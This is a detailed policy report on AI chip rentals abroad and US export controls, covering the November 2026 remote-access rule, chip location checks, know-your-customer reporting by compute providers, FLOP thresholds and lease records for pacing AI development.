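Datasection, a Tokyo company, won rental contracts worth more than $1.2 billion from one large customer for much of its 15,000 Blackwell chips, which were for data centres in Osaka and Sydney. The Financial Times, quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*, identified the customer as Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. Asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that the arrangement did not violate the rules then in force.

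The last column of the table uses the report's earlier assumptions about Blackwell chips and treats each tenant's chips as one cluster.

| Tenant | Owner and location | Blackwell chips | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | about 2,300 | about 16 months |
| ByteDance (planned) | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | about 36,000 | 32 days |
| Tencent | Datasection, Osaka and Sydney | much of 15,000 | at least 77 days |

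INF Tech could not train a frontier model on its chips quickly enough to be useful, but ByteDance could if the Malaysian cluster has the fast network that NVIDIA's racks are designed for.

### From the Diffusion Rule to the Remote Access Security Act

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was the first attempt to limit the chips such data centres could hold. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easy terms for close allies and a ceiling for most other countries. The standard ceiling was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of chip capacity explained below, per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. ByteDance's planned cluster comes to about 1.4 billion units, so it would have exceeded Malaysia's ceiling on its own unless the owner had special authorisation.

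The rule also covered the weights, or trained parameters, of the largest closed models. That would have mattered for rentals because a tenant who trains a model on rented chips keeps the weights after the rental ends. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rescission also removed the category for model weights.

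On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS published a policy statement on training. A supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use its chips to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same applied to a data centre that used its existing chips this way, and to Americans who helped. The statement interprets older rules on weapons and military uses, which still apply. A data centre can easily find out where a customer is headquartered but seldom what a model will eventually be used for, so one with an ordinary commercial customer had little reason to think it needed a licence.

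On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that any company with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence to buy advanced chips, even if the company is outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disagreed over whether the rules had ever allowed such sales without a licence. The clarification made renting more valuable, since a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary clearly could not buy the chips without a licence but could still lease them.

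Congress meanwhile worked on the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The Act defines remote access as the use of a controlled item by "a foreign person through a network connection", according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). BIS could require a licence for access that posed "a serious risk to the national security or foreign policy of the United States", as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Act would not itself forbid any rental. BIS would have to write a rule setting out what cloud companies must check.

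The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, as eeNews Europe reports, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. In June, two House members proposed a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

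### The rule of November 2026

In a statement from Senator Dave McCormick's office (2025), the Senate bill's sponsors had argued that existing law gave BIS "no authority to require a license" for cloud access. BIS worked around this without waiting for Congress. Its new rule still controls the chip, but whether a licence is required now depends on who will use the chip remotely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by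 avoiding questions. Suppliers and data centres have to investigate who their customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly. The rule also covers indirect access, so Datasection would have to identify Tencent as the customer behind an intermediary.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total:

total TPP = number of chips × peak speed × bits per number

where peak speed is in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800. The threshold is then about 760 H100s, or 300 Blackwell chips at 40,000 each. INF Tech's cluster is almost eight times the limit and ByteDance's is 120 times.

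At 40% utilisation, 300 Blackwell chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The limit is therefore far below what frontier training requires, but it allows much smaller work. The laboratory that rented 512 H100s in the SF Compute example would be within the limit even if its parent company were Chinese.

A tenant might try to stay below the limit by renting from several data centres. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources and balance their work as one system. It is less clear whether BIS would also do so if a tenant rented 300 chips from each of eight unrelated landlords, as many in total as INF Tech had in Jakarta, and connected them with its own software. Training methods such as DiLoCo make splitting work across sites more practical, though somewhat less efficient.

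The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre starts providing a Chinese company with more than the permitted amount of computing capacity, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it lawfully imported the chips to serve someone else. A data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is effective against an operator that wants NVIDIA's next generation of chips, but less so against one that is content with the chips it has. Morrison Foerster call the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

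BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos on TikTok. ByteDance could therefore rent a large cluster for TikTok without a licence, but could not use it to train a large language model. Its supplier, Aolani, would have trouble telling the two uses apart, because recommender systems also have to be trained. Without access to ByteDance's code, Aolani would probably have to rely on what ByteDance told it.

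A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenant is. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries unusually high. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with US headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed. A US hyperscaler can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while Aolani waits for permission. W.Media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports that Datasection had planned a cluster of 5,000 B200s in Bangkok. Datasection would also need a licence for any that had not arrived.

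The rule does not appear to cover chips inside the United States, because a chip that never leaves the country has not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap, since it would apply to remote access. It would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for such rules.

| Measure | Conduct covered | Who must check | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chip exports to most of the world and some model weights | Exporters and data centres | No |
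| May 2025 policy statement | Training for Chinese companies with a known military or weapons purpose | Suppliers, data centres and Americans who assist | Yes, through older rules |
| May 2026 statement | Sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | Sellers | Yes |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled items, if BIS writes a rule | To be set by that rule | No |
| November 2026 rule | Large rentals to Chinese companies from data centres abroad | Suppliers and data centres | Yes |

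### What a location check would reveal

Megaspeed, a neocloud founded in Singapore in 2023, became NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). US officials suspect it of passing chips to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a different suspicion, that it sold remote access to Chinese customers. Sending restricted chips to China without a licence would have been illegal throughout, but selling remote access was generally legal until November 2026.

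To tell these apart, an investigator first has to find the chips. Indonesian police went to a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found empty racks and no GPUs (Soeriaatmadja, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry was working with customs to find out whether another subsidiary, SpeedMatrix, had re-exported its chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026).

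Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would make such searches easier by requiring advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was not where it was supposed to be or that someone had tampered with it.

One way to verify location is to time a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The speed of light in optical fibre then limits how far away the chip can be:

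greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip registered in Jakarta after 15 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A chip can seem closer than it is only if someone has copied its key. A slow answer proves little, because slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, and a chip that is switched off gives no answer. Investigators would therefore still have to visit some sites.

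Regular location checks could have alerted BIS to missing chips at Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary long before the police arrived. They would have revealed nothing wrong with INF Tech's chips, which were in Jakarta, where Indosat had put them. A leased chip's location shows the landlord's building and which country's courts and police can reach the hardware, but not who the tenant is. To enforce the November rule, a BIS official would need a customer record as well as the chip's location.

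### Priority for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act would have addressed a different worry, that foreign sales leave too few chips for Americans. Before exporting advanced chips to China or another country of concern, a company would have had to certify that it had offered them to US buyers first and had no unfilled US orders. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final text.

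Leasing would have weakened the Act in two ways. Aolani's purchase of chips for ByteDance to use would probably not have triggered the right of first refusal, because Aolani is not a Chinese company. And an American buyer that exercised the right could have immediately rented the chips to a foreign customer.

The Act would also have done little for an American start-up that rents chips. If CoreWeave bought chips that would otherwise have gone abroad, rents might fall, but the start-up would still compete with Meta and OpenAI for the capacity. To give such start-ups priority, Congress would have to regulate leases, for example by requiring owners to offer some capacity to domestic tenants first. That would interfere with the market much more than a certificate attached to an export licence.

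### Does renting undo the controls?

Supporters of tighter rules argue that the controls are meant to limit China's computing capacity, and that a rented chip provides as much capacity as a purchased one. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act, complaining that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) says the Remote Access Security Act is urgently needed to enforce export controls fully.

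The best reason to agree with them is that a customer can copy a trained model out of the country even though the chips stay where they are. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can send to Shanghai in 27 minutes. If BIS then made Aolani cut ByteDance off, ByteDance could not train its next model on that cluster, but it would still have the one it had just trained.

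NVIDIA and other defenders of the rentals reply that foreign clouds would otherwise buy someone else's chips. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* quotes a statement calling these clouds' business "critical to maintain American technology leadership". Chinese developers who rent NVIDIA GPUs also keep writing software for them and have less reason to adapt it to Huawei's chips. A rented chip is also easier to control than a smuggled one, because it sits in a known building whose owner can switch it off.

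Some evidence suggests that the US government can get a tenant removed from a data centre in another country. After it put SpeedMatrix on its trade blacklist, the data-centre company DayOne dropped SpeedMatrix as a customer, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). But US officials have to know about a tenant before they can act. Journalists, not regulators, revealed all three rentals described above, and for a long time no US rule required the landlords to report them.

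Companies that rent out chips have little reason to monitor or cut off Chinese customers voluntarily. Aolani was planning to expand to about 25 times its size for a single customer, and Datasection had more than $1.2 billion at stake with another. Cutting off a Chinese customer could bankrupt such a company. The claim that rented chips can be monitored and cut off was therefore mostly theoretical before November 2026. The new rule could make it more realistic, because BIS will consider applications case by case and could require the rental company to report on the customer's use as a condition of approval. If BIS refuses nearly every application, the rule will work as a ban, and the argument for keeping customers on American hardware will have little influence.

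Neither side has good figures on how much capacity is involved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not quantify it. The three rentals add up to at most 53,000 Blackwell chips, and ByteDance was considering another 7,000 in Indonesia. Those 60,000 chips have the peak speed of about 150,000 H100s, or 1% of the world total that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025. The true amount could be much larger, since these are only the deals that reporters found, or smaller if some of the chips were never installed.

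One per cent of the world's compute can still matter a great deal to a single developer. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster would equal about 90,000 H100s, a thirteenth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also seem to value these rentals highly. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) describes them hurrying to sign for capacity abroad in the days before the new rule because they feared losing access to NVIDIA's best processors. Their rush suggests that the idle chips in China's western provinces are not a good substitute.

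The companies renting out the chips would bear much of the cost of a refusal. If Aolani has installed all 36,000 chips and BIS turns it down, ByteDance can keep 300, and Aolani will have to find new customers for the rest just as rental prices are falling.

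## Identity checks and reporting by compute providers

The export rule of November 2026 makes data centres abroad find out whether their large customers are Chinese. A broader proposal would make every company that rents out AI chips identify customers who use large amounts of them, wherever those customers come from. It is based on the know-your-customer (KYC) checks used by banks, which have to establish who their clients are, keep records and report suspicious activity.

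*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how identity checks could work for AI. Egan and Heim prefer these checks to a ban on renting to Chinese customers, because a provider can measure how much computing a customer uses and stop the rental at any time.

Judging by the experience of US banks, a reporting scheme for compute would need real penalties and some way to notice customers who divide up their orders. Banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but few did so until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Banks then filed far more reports, and some customers began splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

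### What a provider would ask

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would record a large customer's registered name, address, tax number and directors. It would also record the date of birth, nationality and home address of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would check these details against official registers, ask what the compute is for and, where relevant, look into subtenants. The government would define high-risk profiles, such as a company with unclear funding, and the provider would report customers that matched them. The checks could also stop an AI system from renting chips for itself, because every large customer would have to be a real legal entity.

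The checks would apply once a customer's total FLOP reached a threshold, and a provider can estimate that total from the chip-hours it bills. Egan and Heim suggest an initial threshold of about the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, or roughly 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP on the estimate quoted earlier. Under their proposal, the provider would warn customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks. A customer running 4,096 H100s at 40% utilisation would receive the warnings after 74 and 119 days and reach the threshold after 148.

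A provider would usually notice sooner, because a customer who wants thousands of GPUs generally has to negotiate with its sales staff. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to use either far less than the threshold or far more.

However, the compute billed to a customer is a poor measure of the compute used to train any single model. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total compute may be two to four times that of the final run. A customer at the threshold may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter to a half of that compute. Providers can still use billed compute to decide whose identity to check, but it is too imprecise to determine whether a model falls under a particular law.

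### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues go further, proposing four roles for compute providers. As securers, providers would protect the models on their machines from theft. Providers' ordinary defences can stop an opportunistic thief but probably not a government's hackers, so Heim and colleagues recommend stricter standards for sites capable of frontier training.

Compute providers would keep usage data, most of which they already collect. After an accident or an attack, investigators could use the data to trace a model to the company that trained it.

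Verifying takes more active work, because the provider has to compare what a developer has declared with what the rented machines are doing. If a law required developers to notify the government before a large training run, for example, the provider could ask for proof of notification before handing over the cluster.

Providers would act as enforcers by slowing, suspending or refusing service. They can already close a customer's account within minutes, but they cannot yet block one dangerous model without interrupting the customer's other work, because they would have to know which model each machine was running.

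The last two roles create a conflict of interest when the provider also develops models. Heim and colleagues worry that such a company would cover for its own lab or a close partner, and they recommend outside scrutiny and a scheme for whistleblowers. SpaceX's lease to Anthropic raises the opposite worry, that a provider required to cut off customers who break the rules could use that power against a rival. It would be safer for a regulator to decide when to cut off a customer and for the provider only to carry out the decision.

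### Judging a workload from outside

Heim and colleagues sort the data that providers could use by how much it reveals and how easily a customer could falsify it:

| Data | What it can reveal | Can the customer mislead the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Yes, for much of it |
| Chips rented and hours | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly |
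| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the chips are working on one task | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | The type of work and the approximate FLOP | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model learned and which tests it took | Providers normally do not see these |

A large training run keeps thousands of chips almost constantly busy. The chips exchange data in a regular pattern and have little contact with the internet. Inference involves a continuous flow of requests and answers, and the load rises and falls with demand.

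Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment with records of more than 3,000 GPU jobs from a computing centre at MIT, in which a program distinguished ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But the experimenters had run most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so jobs on a commercial cloud would be harder to classify.

Even a 5% error rate could be too high for software that detects frontier training. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000 customers with large clusters are training frontier models, and the software misjudges 5% of them and 5% of the rest. It would flag nine or ten of the frontier developers and about 50 other customers, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that customers declare what they are doing and that the provider follow up when the data do not match the declaration.

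The patterns also change as training methods change. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many practice answers and learns from the results. Generating these answers looks much like serving customers, so a classifier built on training runs from 2024 could mistake a growing share of today's training for inference.

### What became law

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those that trained very large models. As Heim and colleagues note, critics objected that the identity checks covered all cloud computing, however small the customer.

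The reporting duty came from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. It also required companies to report the location of any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He left in place his own order of January 2021, the basis for the identity checks, but the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

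The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew his call on 8 December for the US government to require cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behaviour.

A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer with enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, the law that followed a year later, has no such requirement.

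| Measure | Threshold | Who has the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developer | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developer, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Developer, mainly above $500 million in revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
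| US proposal of January 2024 | Any foreign customer for identity checks, 10^26 FLOP for reports | Compute provider | Apparently never final |
| US export rule of November 2026 | About 760 H100s for a Chinese customer | Chip supplier and data centre | In force |

The EU Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act calls the developer the model's "provider", meaning the company that makes the model available, not the one that rents out the chips. The two state laws require the large developers they cover to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

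So all three laws depend on the developer to count its own FLOP. Labs usually keep that number secret from competitors, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has crossed a threshold without reporting it. A compute provider's bill would be an independent check on the developer's count, much as an employer's wage report lets a tax office check a worker's tax return.

### A lease record for a chain of four companies

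Identifying the customer is harder when several companies separate the chips' owner from the user. Suppose an investment company owns 4,096 H100s in Texas and leases them to a neocloud for five years. The neocloud rents them to a start-up for one year. The start-up needs only half of them in the spring, so it sublets 2,048 to another developer for 60 days.

| Company | What it knows | What it may not know |
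|---|---|---|
| Owner | Where the chips are and whether the neocloud pays | Who uses them |
| Neocloud | The start-up's identity and how busy each machine is | That half the machines now serve someone else |
| Start-up | The subtenant's name, dates and price | Who controls the subtenant and what it is training |
| Subtenant | Its own model and data | Whether the owner could take back the chips if the neocloud defaults |

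The information that a regulator would want exists, but no single company has all of it. A short record for each lease would bring it together:

| Field | Entry for the subtenant | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| End user | Legal name and beneficial owners | Start-up, with a check by the neocloud |
| GPUs | 2,048 H100s on one fast network | Neocloud |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 April 2027 | Sublease |
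| Location | Address of the data centre in Texas | Owner |
| Right of recall | Start-up on seven days' notice, neocloud at once if the start-up stops paying | Sublease and main lease |

The neocloud is probably the best company to file the record, because it runs the machines and can confirm most of the entries. Its contract would have to require the start-up to name any subtenant. If the start-up resold its time through a market such as SF Compute's, the market operator would already know both parties.

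Without the record, the neocloud would attribute all the computing on the 4,096 chips to the start-up. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the total over the 60 days would be 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the EU's threshold, although each developer would have used half of that. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the subtenant could do 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP by itself if it trained entirely in 8 bits. The lease record would not show which format it used.

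A regulator could use the right of recall to identify who can stop the work. In this case the start-up must give a week's notice. The neocloud can switch off the machines at once, but its contract allows this only if the start-up stops paying. A law requiring providers to halt a dangerous training run would have to override such terms, or providers would risk a lawsuit each time they obeyed it.

Each provider sees only the part of a customer's computing that runs on its own machines. Large developers rent from many providers for ordinary business reasons, so somebody has to add up the records to learn how much compute one developer controls. A regulator could do it, or providers could compare their customer lists. For this comparison, Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. They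 warn that US competition law may restrict even this limited cooperation between rivals, and recommend that the authorities publish guidance first.

### Privacy, cost and foreign providers

Cloud customers pay partly for confidentiality, and many would object to a provider reporting on them. To address this, the proposals don't require access to customers' code or data. Heim and colleagues also point out that European privacy law protects people much more than companies, and that most of a lease record concerns companies. But beneficial owners' birth dates and home addresses are personal data, and European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending such data to the United States. Providers might therefore have to report a European customer's details to the customer's own government, which could share what was necessary. Heim and colleagues suggest agreements of this kind with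 close allies.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern for the large labs. A compute provider already knows how many chips a lab rents and when, but with reporting, this information could also leak from a regulator or reach other providers. To limit that risk, providers could keep the records themselves and hand them over only in response to a legal request or when there is reasonable suspicion that a customer has broken the rules.

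The cost of KYC in banking is discouraging. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. But banks have to check millions of people, while the supply of chips limits the number of very large compute users. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The world had 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for fewer than 500 such runs in that time even if they did nothing else. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the maximum would be under 5,000.

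A thorough check would also cost little compared with the rent. At $100,000, it would add 0.05% to the cost of a $210 million training run and 0.5% to that of a $21 million one. Small providers would rarely have to carry out such a check. The film studio with 24 A100s, for example, would need more than a century to supply 10^25 FLOP. However, a marketplace that combined thousands of such machines for one customer might have to keep records.

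Small providers would find the cost of compliance much harder to bear if the rules covered every customer. The identity checks in the 2024 proposal would have covered every foreign customer. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls only for "risk-based" checks on customers who obtain frontier-scale compute or access to high-risk capabilities, although Microsoft has a large compliance department and could benefit from a burden on its smaller competitors.

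Customers who dislike the checks could rent from a provider in another country. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, most of them owned by US companies. Checks required by the United States alone could therefore cover much of the market at first, but stricter US rules might help foreign competitors grow.

Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar checks. This would work as long as those countries could not buy good enough chips elsewhere, and it could speed up the search for alternatives. Microsoft prefers an international baseline with the same triggers for closer checks and the same minimum records. In banking, the Financial Action Task Force similarly sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them. But most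 governments want to stop money laundering, while some may see lax rules on compute as a way to attract data centres.

### Thresholds that age

A FLOP threshold works only if dangerous models need a lot of compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figures include reinforcement learning. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore fall below the threshold in the California and New York laws.

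Anthropic's largest models may still exceed it. A reply to backslashN points out that "most" allows for exceptions and guesses that Claude Mythos and Fable took more. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the same day that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

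David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it would burden smaller developers and give well-funded labs an advantage. He said leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure two days after that report shows that some leading models take less than a tenth of his figure.

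Sacks has a point about smaller developers. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million at $3 per H100-hour, and Sarvam's subsidised allocation in India would be enough for two such runs. A company of that size might struggle to pay for the safety tests and audits that a large lab can afford, but it would have much less trouble telling its compute provider who owns it. Lawmakers could therefore set a low threshold for identity checks and reserve the expensive duties for developers with high revenue, as California and New York already do.

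Lowering the threshold once would not be enough if algorithms keep improving. If they become *g* times more efficient each year, the compute needed to match a given model after *t* years is

compute needed = original compute / *g*^*t*

Suppose training efficiency triples every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 4 × 10^23 in five. Renting enough H100s for a 4 × 10^23 FLOP run costs less than $1 million. A threshold lowered each year to keep covering models of the same capability would eventually apply to thousands of ordinary customers, while one that stayed at 10^26 would miss a growing number of capable models.

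Egan and Heim foresaw this in 2023 and recommended regular reviews. They also argued that the threshold could rise if society became better at coping with a given capability, so it would not have to fall every time an older model's capabilities took less compute to reproduce. In the EU, the Commission may already change the threshold or classify a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting in 2027.

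Regulators could also measure capability directly. Kaplan discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Loss reflects better algorithms but misses what the model learns from reinforcement learning, and compute providers can't measure it. If the law relied on loss or test scores alone, providers would have only their customers' identities and the number of chips rented to verify.

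### Why a pause would need lease records

Some developers and researchers now want to deliberately slow, or "pace", AI development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed for legislation, including a speed limit to keep AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and evaluators inside the labs with the same access as employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a lab divides its compute among uses and having outside evaluators monitor such figures.

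Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how reporting could support a limit on the share of compute that labs use to make models more capable. Each lab would log every job with its user, chip type, GPU-hours and dates. It would publish the share, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check it. In their example, the share is 64% before any slowdown. In a summary with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

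A lab's logs cover only the chips it discloses, and Dean and Larsen identify outside compute as one of the main loopholes. Suppose a lab reports one million GPUs and uses 150,000 of them, or 15%, for capabilities research. If a partner also rents 100,000 GPUs for the lab and uses them all for this research, the true share is 250,000 out of 1.1 million, or about 23%. An auditor inside the lab might never find out. If compute providers gave the auditor records naming the end user, the auditor could compare the GPU-hours they supplied with those in the lab's logs.

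If this lab had previously used 64% of its GPUs for capabilities research, the cap would also free 490,000 of them for other work. The lab could use them to serve more customers, as Dean and Larsen intend, or sublet them to a developer outside the agreement, who would continue the capabilities research. An owner with a right of recall could have the same effect by taking back leased chips to train its own models.

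Records kept for later investigations would often reach a regulator too late to enforce a pause. On the assumptions used earlier, the 110,000 GPUs that Google leases from SpaceX could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 10.5 days, less than one of Dean and Larsen's two-week reporting periods. The regulator would have to know who was leasing a cluster of that size before the lease began. Providers would then have to report large leases in advance, which would protect their tenants' plans less than handing over records only on suspicion.

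Better algorithms also weaken a pause. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Lease records could not show what a developer had learned to do with 3,000 GPUs, but they would still show who had the largest clusters, which let a developer run more experiments and serve more copies of a model than its rivals.
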